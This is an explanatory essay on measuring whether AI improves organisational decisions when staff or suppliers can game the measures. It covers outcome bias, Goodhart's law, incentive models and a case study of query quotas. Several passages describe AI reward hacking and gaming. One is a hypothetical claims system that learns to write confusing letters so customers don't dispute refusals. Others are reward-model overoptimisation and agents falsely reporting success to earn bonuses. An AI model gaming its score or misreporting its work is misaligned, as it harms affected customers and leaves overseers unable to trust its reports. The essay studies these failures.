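# Measuring whether AI improves an organisation's decisions when the measured can game the measure

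## What is measured, and why measures fail under pressure

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide which insurance claims to pay, whom to lend to and which cases to investigate, and most would like to know whether AI has improved their decisions. This is a question for evaluation research, the branch of social science that studies whether a change in policy or practice worked. Evaluators have struggled for half a century with the fact that the people who supply the figures often stand to gain or lose by them.

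A hypothetical motor insurer buys an AI system that reads each claim file and recommends paying, refusing or investigating, while a human handler still makes the decision. After a year the board asks the claims director whether decisions have improved. She reports that the average payout has fallen by 6 per cent, that handlers close files twice as fast, and that more customers say they are satisfied. These figures could all be accurate even if decisions are no better. A mild winter could lower the average payout by reducing the number of bad crashes, handlers can close files faster by reading them less carefully, and the claims department runs the satisfaction survey itself. The director's bonus and the supplier's contract both depend on the board's verdict.

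### Good decisions that lose

Decision quality is how well somebody chose, given what they could have known at the time. The outcome is what happened afterwards, which depends on both the choice and luck. As an invented example, suppose two handlers at an insurer can each settle a claim for £6,000 or contest it, and only cost matters. The insurer pays nothing if it wins a contested claim and £20,000 if it loses. The first handler's file gives the insurer an 80 per cent chance of winning, so contesting costs £4,000 on average and she is right to contest. She loses, and the insurer pays £20,000. The second handler's file gives it a 20 per cent chance, so contesting costs £16,000 on average and he ought to settle. He contests anyway and wins, and the insurer pays nothing. A manager who looked only at the payments would rate him above her, even though she made the better decision.

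Luck averages out over many cases, but slowly. Suppose AI advice really does raise the insurer's success rate in contested claims from 75 to 80 per cent. If the board compares 100 claims contested with AI and 100 contested without it, there is still more than a one-in-five chance that the AI group will do no better. With 1,000 claims on each side, the chance drops below one in a hundred. A motor insurer has enough claims for the larger comparison, but a firm that uses AI to choose acquisitions makes too few decisions.

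People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome, even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, at an 8 per cent risk of death. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Each student rated both versions, which were spaced apart in the questionnaire, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably narrowed the gap.

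Baron and Hershey also ran the experiment with money, because the students might have suspected that the doctor knew something the description left out. In this version, a man chose between $200 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, raters gave his choice of the gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing. When he chose the safe $200, the outcome of the gamble he had turned down also affected his rating, which was 15.1 if the gamble would have failed and 9.3 if it would have paid.

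The bias also affected predictions about the person. In another experiment, raters predicted that a physician would be less competent in future after a bad result, even though the instructions said that other hospital staff carried out the procedure. In the last experiment, students said whether they would let a classmate choose between decks of cards for them. They became more willing after the classmate had won and less willing after a loss. This held even in a version where the losing classmate had reasoned better. A black card from a deck of unknown composition is a reason to switch decks, and the loser had switched.

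These samples were small, but the main result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. On the same scale from −3 to 3, participants gave decisions that ended well an average of 1.78 and decisions that ended badly 0.68. Even the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count showed the bias (1.71 against 0.96). Comparing the two studies, I find it odd that seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey questioned after their first experiment rejected outcomes as a criterion, whereas the online participants mostly endorsed it.

 

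A board that reviews AI-assisted decisions after the fact will therefore probably mark down the unlucky ones, and some of its members will think that fair. They would be partly right. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are fair evidence when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, especially when decision-makers have a motive to deceive the judge about it. The insurer's board is in that position. It could ask to see the reasoning on each file, which bears directly on decision quality, but the handlers write the files. Payments and court results depend heavily on luck, but they are harder for handlers to invent.

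### Compared with what?

Even with a perfect measure of decision quality, the board could not determine what the AI system contributed, because an insurer that makes excellent decisions may have made them before it bought the system. AI's effect is the difference between the decisions an organisation makes with AI and those the same organisation would have made without it, which nobody observes. The director's report uses last year's decisions as a substitute, but last year had different weather, different claimants and perhaps different handlers.

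The decisions themselves create a second gap in the evidence. A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lender with an AI system refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants, and that 28 of the 700 borrowers default, a rate of 4 per cent. The lender's records would be the same whether 40 per cent or 5 per cent of the refused applicants would have defaulted. In the first case, the system screened out a good deal of risk. In the second, it turned away 285 people who would have repaid in order to avoid 15 who would not.

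This also makes it easy for the lender to flatter its figures, since it can usually lower the default rate by refusing everyone who looks at all doubtful. Insurers' records miss errors too. If a customer accepts a wrongful refusal, there is no ruling against the insurer, and if the insurer pays a fraudulent claim without noticing, it records the claim as valid. More data of the same kind will not supply the missing outcomes, but making some of the decisions at random can.

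### Who controls the record

If a unit has reasons to shade the figures it is judged on, it makes sense to look for measures it does not control. An external signal is a measure that someone outside the unit's control records, resolves or checks. Whether a measure qualifies depends on who chooses the cases, who records the result, and who can change the record.

The insurer's customer survey does badly on all three counts. The claims department decides whom to ask, so it can send the form to customers it has just paid and leave out those whose claims it refused. It also collects the answers, and can drop responses as incomplete or reword the question next year if the scores are disappointing. It can do all this without anyone lying. A polling company could record the answers instead, but if the department still supplied the list of names, it would keep its most useful way to influence the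 scores.

A court ruling is a much better signal, because a judge records the result and only the courts can alter it. But the insurer can still influence which cases reach judgment. The customer decides whether to sue, but the insurer can settle every case it expects to lose and let only its strong cases go to judgment. A rising success rate in court could then reflect better claims decisions or just more generous last-minute settlements. So a signal can be external in one respect and open to influence in another. An external signal may also measure the wrong thing. Courts rule on the evidence before them, which may include facts that no handler could have known when she refused the claim.

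### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of what happens to measures under pressure comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to target the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of adding up cash and bank deposits) that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls, in an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates the banks had targeted. Britain had changed its approach in 1971, and Goodhart calls the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in his original paper, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984).

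Charles Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a joke, and says he based it on limited empirical observation, with no deeper analysis. Radix UK's *Big data* quotes an interview for the book *Tickbox*, in which he said the throwaway line had made him better known than perhaps hundreds of serious academic articles had.

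Other people gave Goodhart's law its present wording. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, put it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's commentary on the auditing of British universities, wrote the version that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version is catchier than Goodhart's but also stronger, because it allows no exceptions, whereas Goodhart described a tendency in statistical relationships.

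Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote about research methods, reached a similar conclusion from social programmes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that he arguably has the better claim to having reached it first. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it become, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was meant to track. Goodhart's sentence covers the measure becoming uninformative, but not this harm to the work itself.

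Campbell's example of police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, shows how pressure to raise a number can corrupt both the number and the justice system. Officers could fail to record a complaint, or delay recording it until they had solved the crime, and outsiders could hardly check because no independent record of complaints existed. Some burglars caught in the act also got lighter sentences the more unsolved burglaries they confessed to, including, it seems, burglaries they had not committed.

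### Gaming, improvement and honest confusion

A measure can improve under pressure because people are doing the job better, which is the usual reason for offering rewards. Suppose the insurer starts to pay bonuses for a low rate of disputed refusals, and the rate falls by half. Handlers may now be reading the policies properly and refusing fewer valid claims, or they may have moved the paragraph about the right to complain to the back of the letter. Moving the paragraph would be gaming, which improves a measure without improving what it stands for, but the director's chart would show the same fall in both cases.

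A measure can also mislead managers who have no intention of gaming it. A manager who watches the dispute rate for long enough may come to treat it as fairness itself and forget customers who are too ill or too discouraged to complain. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler named this surrogation, in which managers lose sight of the aim and act as though the measure were the aim. In their experiments, managers did this even when maximising the measure worked against the strategy behind it. Tying pay to the measure made surrogation worse, but it persisted when the researchers removed the incentive. Paying managers on several measures of the strategy reduced the incentive's additional effect. Tayler and other colleagues later found that merely showing managers a measure can be enough to cause surrogation.

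Fines and audits for dishonesty work on people who know they are cheating, so designers of safeguards can't rely on them to stop a manager who sincerely believes in her dispute rate and defends it in good faith.

It can be hard to tell whether people are gaming a measure or are confused about its purpose. In an American experiment in Texarkana, contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. They taught the answers to questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator found out, the contractors replied that the agreed goal had been a higher score on that test, and that they had delivered it. Most observers thought this scandalous. It is hard to say whether the contractors believed their own argument, and the answer made little difference to the school district.

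### Who pushes, and how hard

Targeting pressure is the sum of the rewards and penalties that depend on a measure. Claims handlers feel it through bonuses and appraisals, and they know best which shortcuts they can take. The supplier has a contract to renew, may help to choose the measure, and may have designed the dashboard that displays it.

Managers have a conflict of interest, since they are supposed to police the measure and also benefit when it looks good. Goodhart saw the same conflict among monetary authorities, which often want to show that they have met their own targets and may overlook manipulation by the firms they regulate. A claims director who notices that handlers are relabelling complaints as "enquiries" has an obvious reason not to question it, and so does a board that approved the purchase of the AI system.

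Training an AI system on a score adds a different kind of pressure. Training adjusts the system to raise its score, and this can happen in ways the developers never thought of. AI researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without the intended result. If the insurer's supplier trained its system to minimise disputed refusals, the system might learn to write letters that leave customers too confused to object. This could happen without anyone intending it, and the staff might never notice.

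Measures differ in how well they withstand this pressure. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) argues that the nature of metrics makes some forms of the problem unavoidable. Campbell pointed to indicators that seemed relatively immune, such as the census and the cost-of-living index, and compared Chicago's census with its elections. Elaborate precautions protected the vote and very few protected the census, yet people trusted the census more, and he thought they were right. Jobs, money and power had long depended on the votes, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census figures for political decisions. He conceded that most of his evidence was anecdotal, but the comparison suggests that a lightly guarded number that nothing depends on can be more reliable than a heavily guarded one that determines who gets jobs.

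A "Goodhart-resistant" measure is therefore best understood as one that stays informative about its object under a stated amount of targeting pressure, a condition that formal models can make precise. The insurer's survey might track satisfaction fairly well as long as nobody's pay depends on it, but become worthless once a fifth of the director's salary does. Court rulings could probably stay informative under more pressure than that, at least until the insurer learned which cases to settle to avoid unfavourable rulings.

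## When a measure stays informative: the theory

Economists and computer scientists have built small mathematical models of how measures fail, whether the people being measured cheat or are honest. The models leave out most of what happens in a real organisation, but they show which features of a measure matter and sometimes how much.

### Four ways a proxy fails

A proxy is a measure that stands in for a goal nobody can observe directly. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms that can make a proxy diverge from its goal once people act on the proxy.

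Manheim and Garrabrant call the simplest of the four kinds regressional. Every score contains some error, and the highest score will tend to contain a large one. In an invented example, an insurer tests 100 AI systems for claims handling. The systems' true quality and the test's errors are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the winner will score about 3.5 points above the mean but be only about 1.8 points better than the average system. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is fairly harmless because the insurer still gets a good system. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes it as seemingly the easiest of the four to beat and suggests using Bayes' rule. A buyer who knows how large the errors usually are can lower the winner's score to correct for them,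 in this case by halving its lead over the mean.

Extremal failure happens when a relationship holds over the ordinary range but not beyond it. Handlers who override the AI system in 5 to 10 per cent of cases might make better decisions than handlers who never do, because occasional overrides show that they read the files. If the insurer promotes the people with the highest override rates, it may promote handlers who reject 40 per cent of the recommendations because they distrust computers. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The insurer may have fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range of data, or the extreme cases may really work differently, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure. Marking down the scores helps little here, because the insurer has no data from the extreme range with which to work out the size of the reduction.

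A causal failure starts when somebody intervenes. Careful handlers write long file notes and also decide well, so the length of the notes is a decent proxy for care. Once the insurer has its AI system draft full notes on every claim, all the notes are long, and their length no longer shows who checked the evidence. Something similar can happen when developers train an AI system with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that gives long answers higher scores because informative answers tend to be long. Training the system to raise its score then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a causal failure doesn't require ignorance. A wind farm can change the wind speeds that its builders measured correctly beforehand.

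Adversarial failures involve a second party with its own aims. A supplier that knows how the insurer will score systems can submit only those that score well and cost a lot to run. The insurer then picks an expensive system, even though nobody altered a score. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Similarly, if an insurer paid handlers for every AI error they caught, they might upload blurred scans to cause more errors.

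### Rewarding the tasks that are easy to count

Most jobs consist of several tasks, and a measure usually covers only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what this means for pay. In their model, an employee divides her effort among tasks at some cost to herself. The employer sees noisy signals of her work, which may miss some tasks altogether, and pays a salary plus a bonus proportional to the signals. The best contract maximises

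B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

where t is the list of efforts, B their value to the employer and C their cost to the employee. The last term is the cost of the risk she bears, which depends on the bonus rates α, the noise in the signals Σ and her dislike of risk r.

For most of their results, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the burden of the employee's work depends only on the total attention she gives it. A bonus on one task then makes her work harder and also draws her attention away from the other tasks.

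Suppose a claims handler divides six hours a day between closing files, which the computer counts, and checking the AI system's recommendations, which nobody can count properly. Each task is worth little without the other, so let the value of her day be the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. On a flat salary, she spends three hours on each, and the value is 9. With a bonus for every closed file, she spends five hours closing files and one hour checking, and the value falls to 5. Even if the bonus persuades her to work two more hours, all spent closing files, the value only rises to 7. In both cases the insurer pays more for a less valuable day's work, while its count of closed files goes up.

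Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a flat wage can be the best contract even when the employer has good, objective measures of output and employees respond strongly to bonuses. The harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the bonus on the measurable task should be. They had in mind an American argument about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected such teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover. An employer has the same problem if it rewards staff for how often they use an AI tool but cannot see whether they use it sensibly.

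They also suggest putting the easily measured tasks into one job and the remaining tasks into another, with strong incentives only in the first. An insurer might have one team close files and another check the AI system's advice, with bonuses only for the closing team. This works only if the two tasks can be separated, which is doubtful if the person who closes the file has to understand why the advice was wrong. Prendergast (1999), in a review of research on incentives, predicts that employers will avoid explicit performance pay in jobs where workers have a lot of room to shift effort between tasks. Deciding when to trust an AI system looks like a job of that kind.

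Noise in a measure is often a less serious defect than a mismatch between the measure and the goal. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that when pay depends on something other than the employer's real objective, incentives will generally fall short of the ideal, even if the employee does not mind risk. The effort that raises the measure must also advance the goal, and a strong past correlation between measure and goal does not guarantee that it will.

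Suppose claims departments with high satisfaction scores have always made better decisions, because good managers produce both. An hour spent checking evidence raises decision quality by 3 points and satisfaction by 1 point. An hour spent making letters friendlier raises satisfaction by 4 points and doesn't change decision quality. If the insurer pays a bonus for satisfaction, it will get friendlier letters, no matter how closely satisfaction used to track decision quality.

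*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) later separated two properties of performance measures, distortion and risk. Risk comes from noise, and a large insurer can reduce it by averaging over many cases. Averaging does not reduce distortion, since a bigger satisfaction survey would only measure the effect of the letters more precisely. For a board with plenty of cases, a noisy external signal may therefore be more useful than a steady one that staff can raise with the wrong kind of work.

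### Why it can pay to ignore some of the evidence

A board that expects gaming still has to decide how much weight to give a measure. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) solves this problem for a simple case. Its examples include search engines that rank websites and banks that lend on credit scores. The same model can describe an insurance group that rates its branches on how well they decide claims with an AI system to set their budgets. The board cannot observe decision quality, so it relies on a score, such as one derived from the rate of disputed refusals.

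Each branch has two traits. Its true quality is the score it would get if nothing depended on the score. Its gaming ability covers its skill at inflating the score, the resources it has for this and its willingness to do it. Each extra point of inflation costs more than the last, so a branch stops when the next point costs more than it brings in. It therefore inflates its score in proportion to the weight b that the board puts on it:

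score = true quality + (b × gaming ability)

Frankel and Kartik write this as x = η + mβγ. Their m stands for how easy the data are to manipulate and how much is at stake, and it equals 1 here. The board sets each rating at b times the score plus a constant, and wants the rating to be as close as possible to true quality. Assume that the two traits are independent and that each has a variance of 1. The constant takes care of the averages. In terms of differences from the average, the error in a rating is then b² × gaming ability minus (1 − b) × true quality. Squaring this and averaging over the branches gives

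expected squared error = (1 − b)² + b⁴

The term (1 − b)² is the loss from giving too little weight to real differences in quality, and b⁴ is the loss from gaming. The loss from gaming rises so quickly because branches inflate their scores in proportion to the weight b, the board multiplies that inflation by b again, and squaring the result gives the fourth power.

A naive board would choose b = 1, because score and quality were identical in old data from when nothing depended on the score. Once the branches respond, the expected squared error is 0 + 1 = 1. The board would get the same error by setting b = 0, which means ignoring the scores and rating every branch as average.

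The board might notice the problem and estimate the weight again from the new data. When branches respond to a weight of b, the best weight for the resulting data is 1/(1 + b²), which is also the share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality. Starting from b = 1, the new estimate is 0.5. Branches game less at 0.5, so the next estimate rises to 0.8. The following estimates are 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight settles where b = 1/(1 + b²), at about 0.68, with an error of 0.318. Frankel and Kartik call this the fixed point. At this weight, the board is making the best possible linear use of the data it has.

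It could still do better by committing in advance to a lower weight. The error is smallest, at 0.289, when b is about 0.59, the solution of 2b³ + b = 1.

| Weight b | How the board might arrive at it | Share of score variation that reflects quality | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It ignores the score | 100% | 1.000 |
| 0.59 | It commits in advance to the weight with the lowest error | 74% | 0.289 |
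| 0.68 | It keeps re-estimating until the weight settles | 68% | 0.318 |
| 1 | It trusts data from before the score mattered | 50% | 1.000 |

Under-using the score helps because error comes both from the information that gaming destroys and from the board's failure to make full use of what remains. At a weight of 0.68 the board makes full use of what remains, so a slightly lower weight adds almost no error from under-use, while the drop in gaming immediately reduces the error from lost information. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces the lost-information error from 0.318 to 0.258 and adds only 0.031 from under-use.

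Commitment reduces the error by only about 9 per cent in this example. Most of the improvement over the naive board comes from accounting for gaming at all. But Frankel and Kartik show that commitment can matter far more when the best gamers tend to be the worst performers. In an extreme case, the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring the data, while the committed weight gives a nearly perfect rating.

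The commitment is hard to keep because it makes the scores more informative. At a weight of 0.59 the branches game less, so an analyst who studies the scores will find that the best weight is about 0.74. That finding is correct for the data it uses, and anyone defending the lower weight has to argue against it. If the branches' behaviour stayed the same, raising the weight would reduce the error from 0.289 to 0.258. But they would soon respond to the higher weight, and the error would rise to about 0.370, which is worse than at the fixed point.

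Competition makes restraint harder still, because a bank that gives credit scores less weight than the data justify is at a disadvantage to its rivals, and no single bank has much influence on how borrowers manage their scores. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect a competitive market to end up at the fixed point. Companies that choose AI systems by a public benchmark are probably in the same position, since one buyer's restraint would barely change how suppliers prepare for the test.

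The model also makes precise the idea that a measure resists a stated amount of pressure. If m rises from 1 to 2, because twice as much is at stake or the score is twice as easy to inflate, the best committed weight falls to about 0.42 and the lowest achievable error rises to about 0.46, although the score and the branches have not changed.

A measure becomes less informative when branches game it by different amounts. If every branch inflated its score by the same amount, the board could subtract that amount and recover true quality exactly. A measure that every branch games a little can therefore be more useful than one that only a few branches know how to game.

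The result depends on several assumptions. Frankel and Kartik treat inflation as pure gaming, but if the effort to raise scores also produces useful work, the board should give the scores more weight. The board may also value gaming ability for its own sake, for example if branches good at polishing their files also do better in court. With the figures used here, the advice reverses once gaming ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the board wants to reward. The model also allows only straight-line rules. In their slides for *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2020), Frankel and Kartik concede that other rules can typically do better, but argue that straight-line ones are easier to verify and commit to. They offer the model as a qualitative point, so 0.59 is not a weight that any real board should adopt.

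### Rare but enormous errors

A measure can work well for choosing among a few options but fail for choosing among many if a few of its errors are enormous. Suppose an insurer tests different set-ups of an AI system and chooses the one with the highest score. The set-ups' true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The test measures quality exactly, except that one set-up in 1,000 exploits a fault in the scoring program that adds ten points. If the insurer tries ten set-ups, the chance that any of them exploits the fault is only about 1 per cent, so it will almost certainly choose the best one. If it tries 5,000, the chance is over 99 per cent, and it will almost certainly choose a set-up that exploits the fault, which on average is no better than the rest.

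Statisticians describe this in terms of tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. They become rare very fast in a normal distribution (the bell curve) and much more slowly in a power law, which has a thicker tail. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) modelled a measure as the goal plus an error. When the error was normally distributed, they found only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. When the error followed a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal became negatively correlated among the top scores.

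Their model assumed that the error was independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They represent harder optimisation as a rising threshold and examine how the average goal value changes for whatever scores above it.

In one case that Majka and El-Mhamdi consider, true quality and the error in the score are both normally distributed, and quality varies more than the error. Raising the threshold then continues to raise true quality. The share of the increase in score that reflects higher quality approaches the covariance of score and quality divided by the variance of the score. If quality and error are independent and quality has three times the variance of the error, that share is 75 per cent. As the threshold rises, the correlation between score and quality above it falls towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call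 this combination benign. An insurer in this position could use the score to weed out poor AI systems but would learn little from ranking the ones at the top.

In the other case, the error has a heavy tail and the largest errors tend to occur where true quality is lowest. The average true quality of what passes the threshold then falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. With a shape parameter of 3 in the model, doubling a high threshold cuts that average to about a quarter. An AI system that misapplies policies but writes very confident refusal letters could produce this pattern in a dispute rate, because customers would be least likely to challenge its worst decisions.

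When the error is independent of the goal, thicker tails in the error make things worse. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, a thinner tail instead makes true quality fall faster, because they linked the two quantities so that a thinner tail requires an even lower goal value to produce an error of a given size. So a board needs to know whose scores a measure's extreme errors inflate, as well as how large those errors are. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed the example to show what is possible, and they call for research on how common heavy tails are in real applications. A board therefore can't use the result to estimate how likely its own measure is to behave this way.

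### Several checks on the same report

An organisation can also check the same report in several ways. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), a preprint on AI agents that work for one user over long periods, gives a bound on how much gaming would get through. In its model, an agent earns a bonus for reporting success, and each check has some chance of detecting a false report. If the checks fail independently, the chance that a false report escapes them all is the product of their miss rates. Three checks that each catch half of the false reports would together miss 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 of them, or 12.5 per cent. If all three miss the same reports, 50 per cent get through, the same as with one check.

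A small blind spot shared by all the checks can undo much of the benefit of using several. Suppose that a fifth of false reports are invisible to every check, and that three checks each independently catch 62.5 per cent of the rest. Each check still catches half of all false reports, but about 24 per cent escape all three. Adding more checks with the same blind spot can never reduce that share below 20 per cent.

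Su's proof uses elementary probability. Its 12.5 per cent limit applies to the false reports that slip through as a share of all reports submitted. Their share of the reports that pass can be much larger. If an AI supplier submits 100 reports of success and 80 are false, three independent checks would on average remove 70 of the false ones. Of the 30 reports that pass, 10 would be false.

The bound also depends on Su's assumptions that an undetected false report earns the same as a true one, and that the penalty for a detected one at least cancels the gain. A supplier that only loses its fee when caught has nothing to lose by lying, so the checks would catch most false reports without deterring them. If three independent checks each catch half of false reports, the insurer would have to withhold the fee and also impose a fine of more than one-seventh of the fee to make lying unprofitable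 on average. If the checks all miss the same half, the fine would have to exceed the whole fee.

Su notes that independence fails if the agent can influence which check it faces. The preprint's evidence for using several measures is weak. In its simulation, replacing a review based on several metrics with a single measure of success raised the gaming rate only from 11.5 to 11.7 per cent. In an experiment with two real language models on short tasks, at most 1.7 per cent of reported successes were false, so there was almost no gaming for any check to catch.

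### What a resistant signal needs

Under these models, a board judging AI-assisted decisions should use a signal that staff can raise most easily by deciding better. The units under review should differ little in their ability to game it, or the stakes should be low. The size of its errors should be limited, and poor performers should be no more likely than good ones to benefit from the largest errors. If the signal leaves out important parts of the work, the board should attach only weak rewards to it. Where several signals cover the same work, they should miss different things, and the unit should have no say in which one applies to it.

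Court rulings on disputed claims meet some of these conditions. Each case ends in a win or a loss, so no single error can be enormous. A branch can win more often by checking the evidence properly, but it can also do so by settling its weak cases, which may well be cheaper. Branches with experienced lawyers will be better at settling these cases, and in Frankel and Kartik's model such unequal gaming ability makes a measure less informative. The insurer's satisfaction survey also has a limited scale, but friendlier letters raise its scores without improving any decisions.

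It is hard to tell from a signal's past record whether it meets these conditions. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the score tracks quality perfectly as long as nothing depends on it, however good or bad the branches are at gaming. To find out how well its branches can game the score, a board would have to attach some rewards to it and compare it with evidence that the branches cannot influence.

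## Usage counts and self-reports

A company that wants to know whether AI is helping usually starts with the figures it already has. AI software logs every query, and many suppliers charge by the token (a word or part of a word), so a month's usage is available as soon as the month ends. The results of decisions can take much longer to arrive. An insurer, for example, could wait years for the courts to rule on claims that its handlers refused on AI advice. If the logs don't cover what the board wants to know, the company can easily ask staff how many hours AI has saved them.

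Staff decide what goes into a usage log even though they cannot edit it, so it is a less external signal than it looks. A claims handler who asks the AI system for a recipe adds as much to the count as one who asks whether a policy covers flood damage.

Hours saved are harder to measure because nobody can log them. Someone has to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI, then subtract the time it took. If an insurer assumes that AI saves 30 minutes on each of 100,000 claims, it can report 50,000 hours saved. If it assumes 10 minutes, it can report about 17,000. Jacobs reports in *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, credited the company's AI assistant with saving the equivalent of 4,500 years of developers' work. Jassy said it had cut the average time to upgrade an application from 50 developer days to a few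 hours. That total depends heavily on how long the upgrades would have taken by hand.

### A quota of 200 queries

A Chinese medical-device company nearly ran the test the theory calls for when it attached penalties to a measure and later relaxed them. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, obtained the full text and time of every query the company's staff sent to an internal AI assistant in 2025. The company opened the assistant to about 5,000 employees outside production on 1 March, to help them find technical documents, customer records and regulatory material. By the end of the month, only 14.8 per cent had tried it.

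The chief executive's office then required each of them to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the quota faced a warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay, after that. By the end of June, 59.1 per cent had used the assistant at least once.

Many employees were plainly working to the quota of 200 queries a month. In 12 per cent of the monthly records with any use, the employee had submitted exactly 200 queries, and in 95 per cent no more than 220. Economists call this clustering at a threshold bunching, and people who used the tool only when they needed it would have no reason to cluster there. Queries also surged before the deadline. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3 per cent of the month's queries, compared with 7 to 8 per cent for each of the last few days.

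Gong and colleagues classed 31 per cent of the queries as low quality. These either repeated word for word a query the same employee had made that month, or were classified as unrelated to work by a language model that was also given the employee's job. As a check, three people labelled 1,000 of the queries, and the model's labels agreed well with the majority's. Some repeats were probably honest attempts to get a better answer. But the method would not have flagged an employee who invented 50 plausible questions about regulations and ignored the answers, so the true share of padding could be higher than 31 per cent.

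Staff complained that the quota took too much time, and in July headquarters halved it to 100 without looking at what anyone was asking. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and some branches treated the memo as only a guideline. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July, eight more switched by December, and 15 enforced the old quota throughout.

| | Quota of 200 | Quota of 100 |
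|---|---|---|
| Active users who hit the quota exactly | 12% | 11% |
| Active users who exceeded it by more than a tenth | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

These before-and-after figures could also reflect other changes at the company during the year. The muddle over the memo allowed Gong and colleagues to separate the policy's effect from those changes with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group that a policy reached with the change over the same period in a group that it did not. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff in one branch go from 130 queries a month to 90 when their quota falls, while staff in a branch with the old quota go from 120 to 110. The second branch's drop of 10 must have another cause, such as the summer holidays. Researchers using this design assume that the same cause also took 10 off the first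 branch's figure, and they attribute the remaining drop of 30 to the lower quota.

The study applies this reasoning to all the branches and months at once by estimating

Y = α + λ + β × LowerTarget + ε

Y is one employee's number of queries in one month, α is that employee's usual level, and λ is whatever affected the whole company that month. LowerTarget is 1 if the employee's branch had switched to the lower quota by then and 0 otherwise. β is the effect of the lower quota, and ε is the remaining variation.

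The estimate is valid only if the switching branches would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest. Local personnel teams decided when branches switched, and a well-run branch might both read its memos promptly and sell more. Gong and colleagues found no sign of this. Branches that switched resembled those that didn't, earlier usage did not predict the switching date, and trends before the switch were parallel. When they randomly shuffled the switching dates 1,000 times, the real estimates for total queries, low-quality queries and sales were far outside the usual range of estimates from the shuffled dates.

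The lower quota cut usage by about 29 queries per employee a month, or 30 per cent of the average. Repeated and off-task queries made up 26 of the 29. Useful queries fell by 2.7, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 12 to a gain of about six. The estimated loss grew, and became marginally significant, when the model included a separate trend for each branch. The evidence that the lower quota removed padding is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did not reduce useful queries.

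Among more than 500 salespeople, the lower quota raised monthly sales by 7 per cent, with a standard error of 3 points. They worked in only eight branches, which is few for this kind of comparison, but leaving out any one branch barely changed the result. Sales may have risen because the salespeople had more time for customers, used the assistant better or avoided the end-of-month rush, but the data don't show which.

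Neither usage nor sales measures decision quality. A salesperson who no longer has to type queries can visit more hospitals without getting better at choosing which ones to visit, and Gong and colleagues could not see whether anybody acted on the assistant's answers. But the sales figures do show that a manager who watched only the number of queries, and so saw the change as a 30 per cent setback, would have been badly misled.

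### Token leaderboards

Employees will also inflate their usage even when no one threatens to fine them. In 2026 this became common enough among American software developers to get a name, "tokenmaxxing", which means using up tokens to look like a keen adopter of AI.

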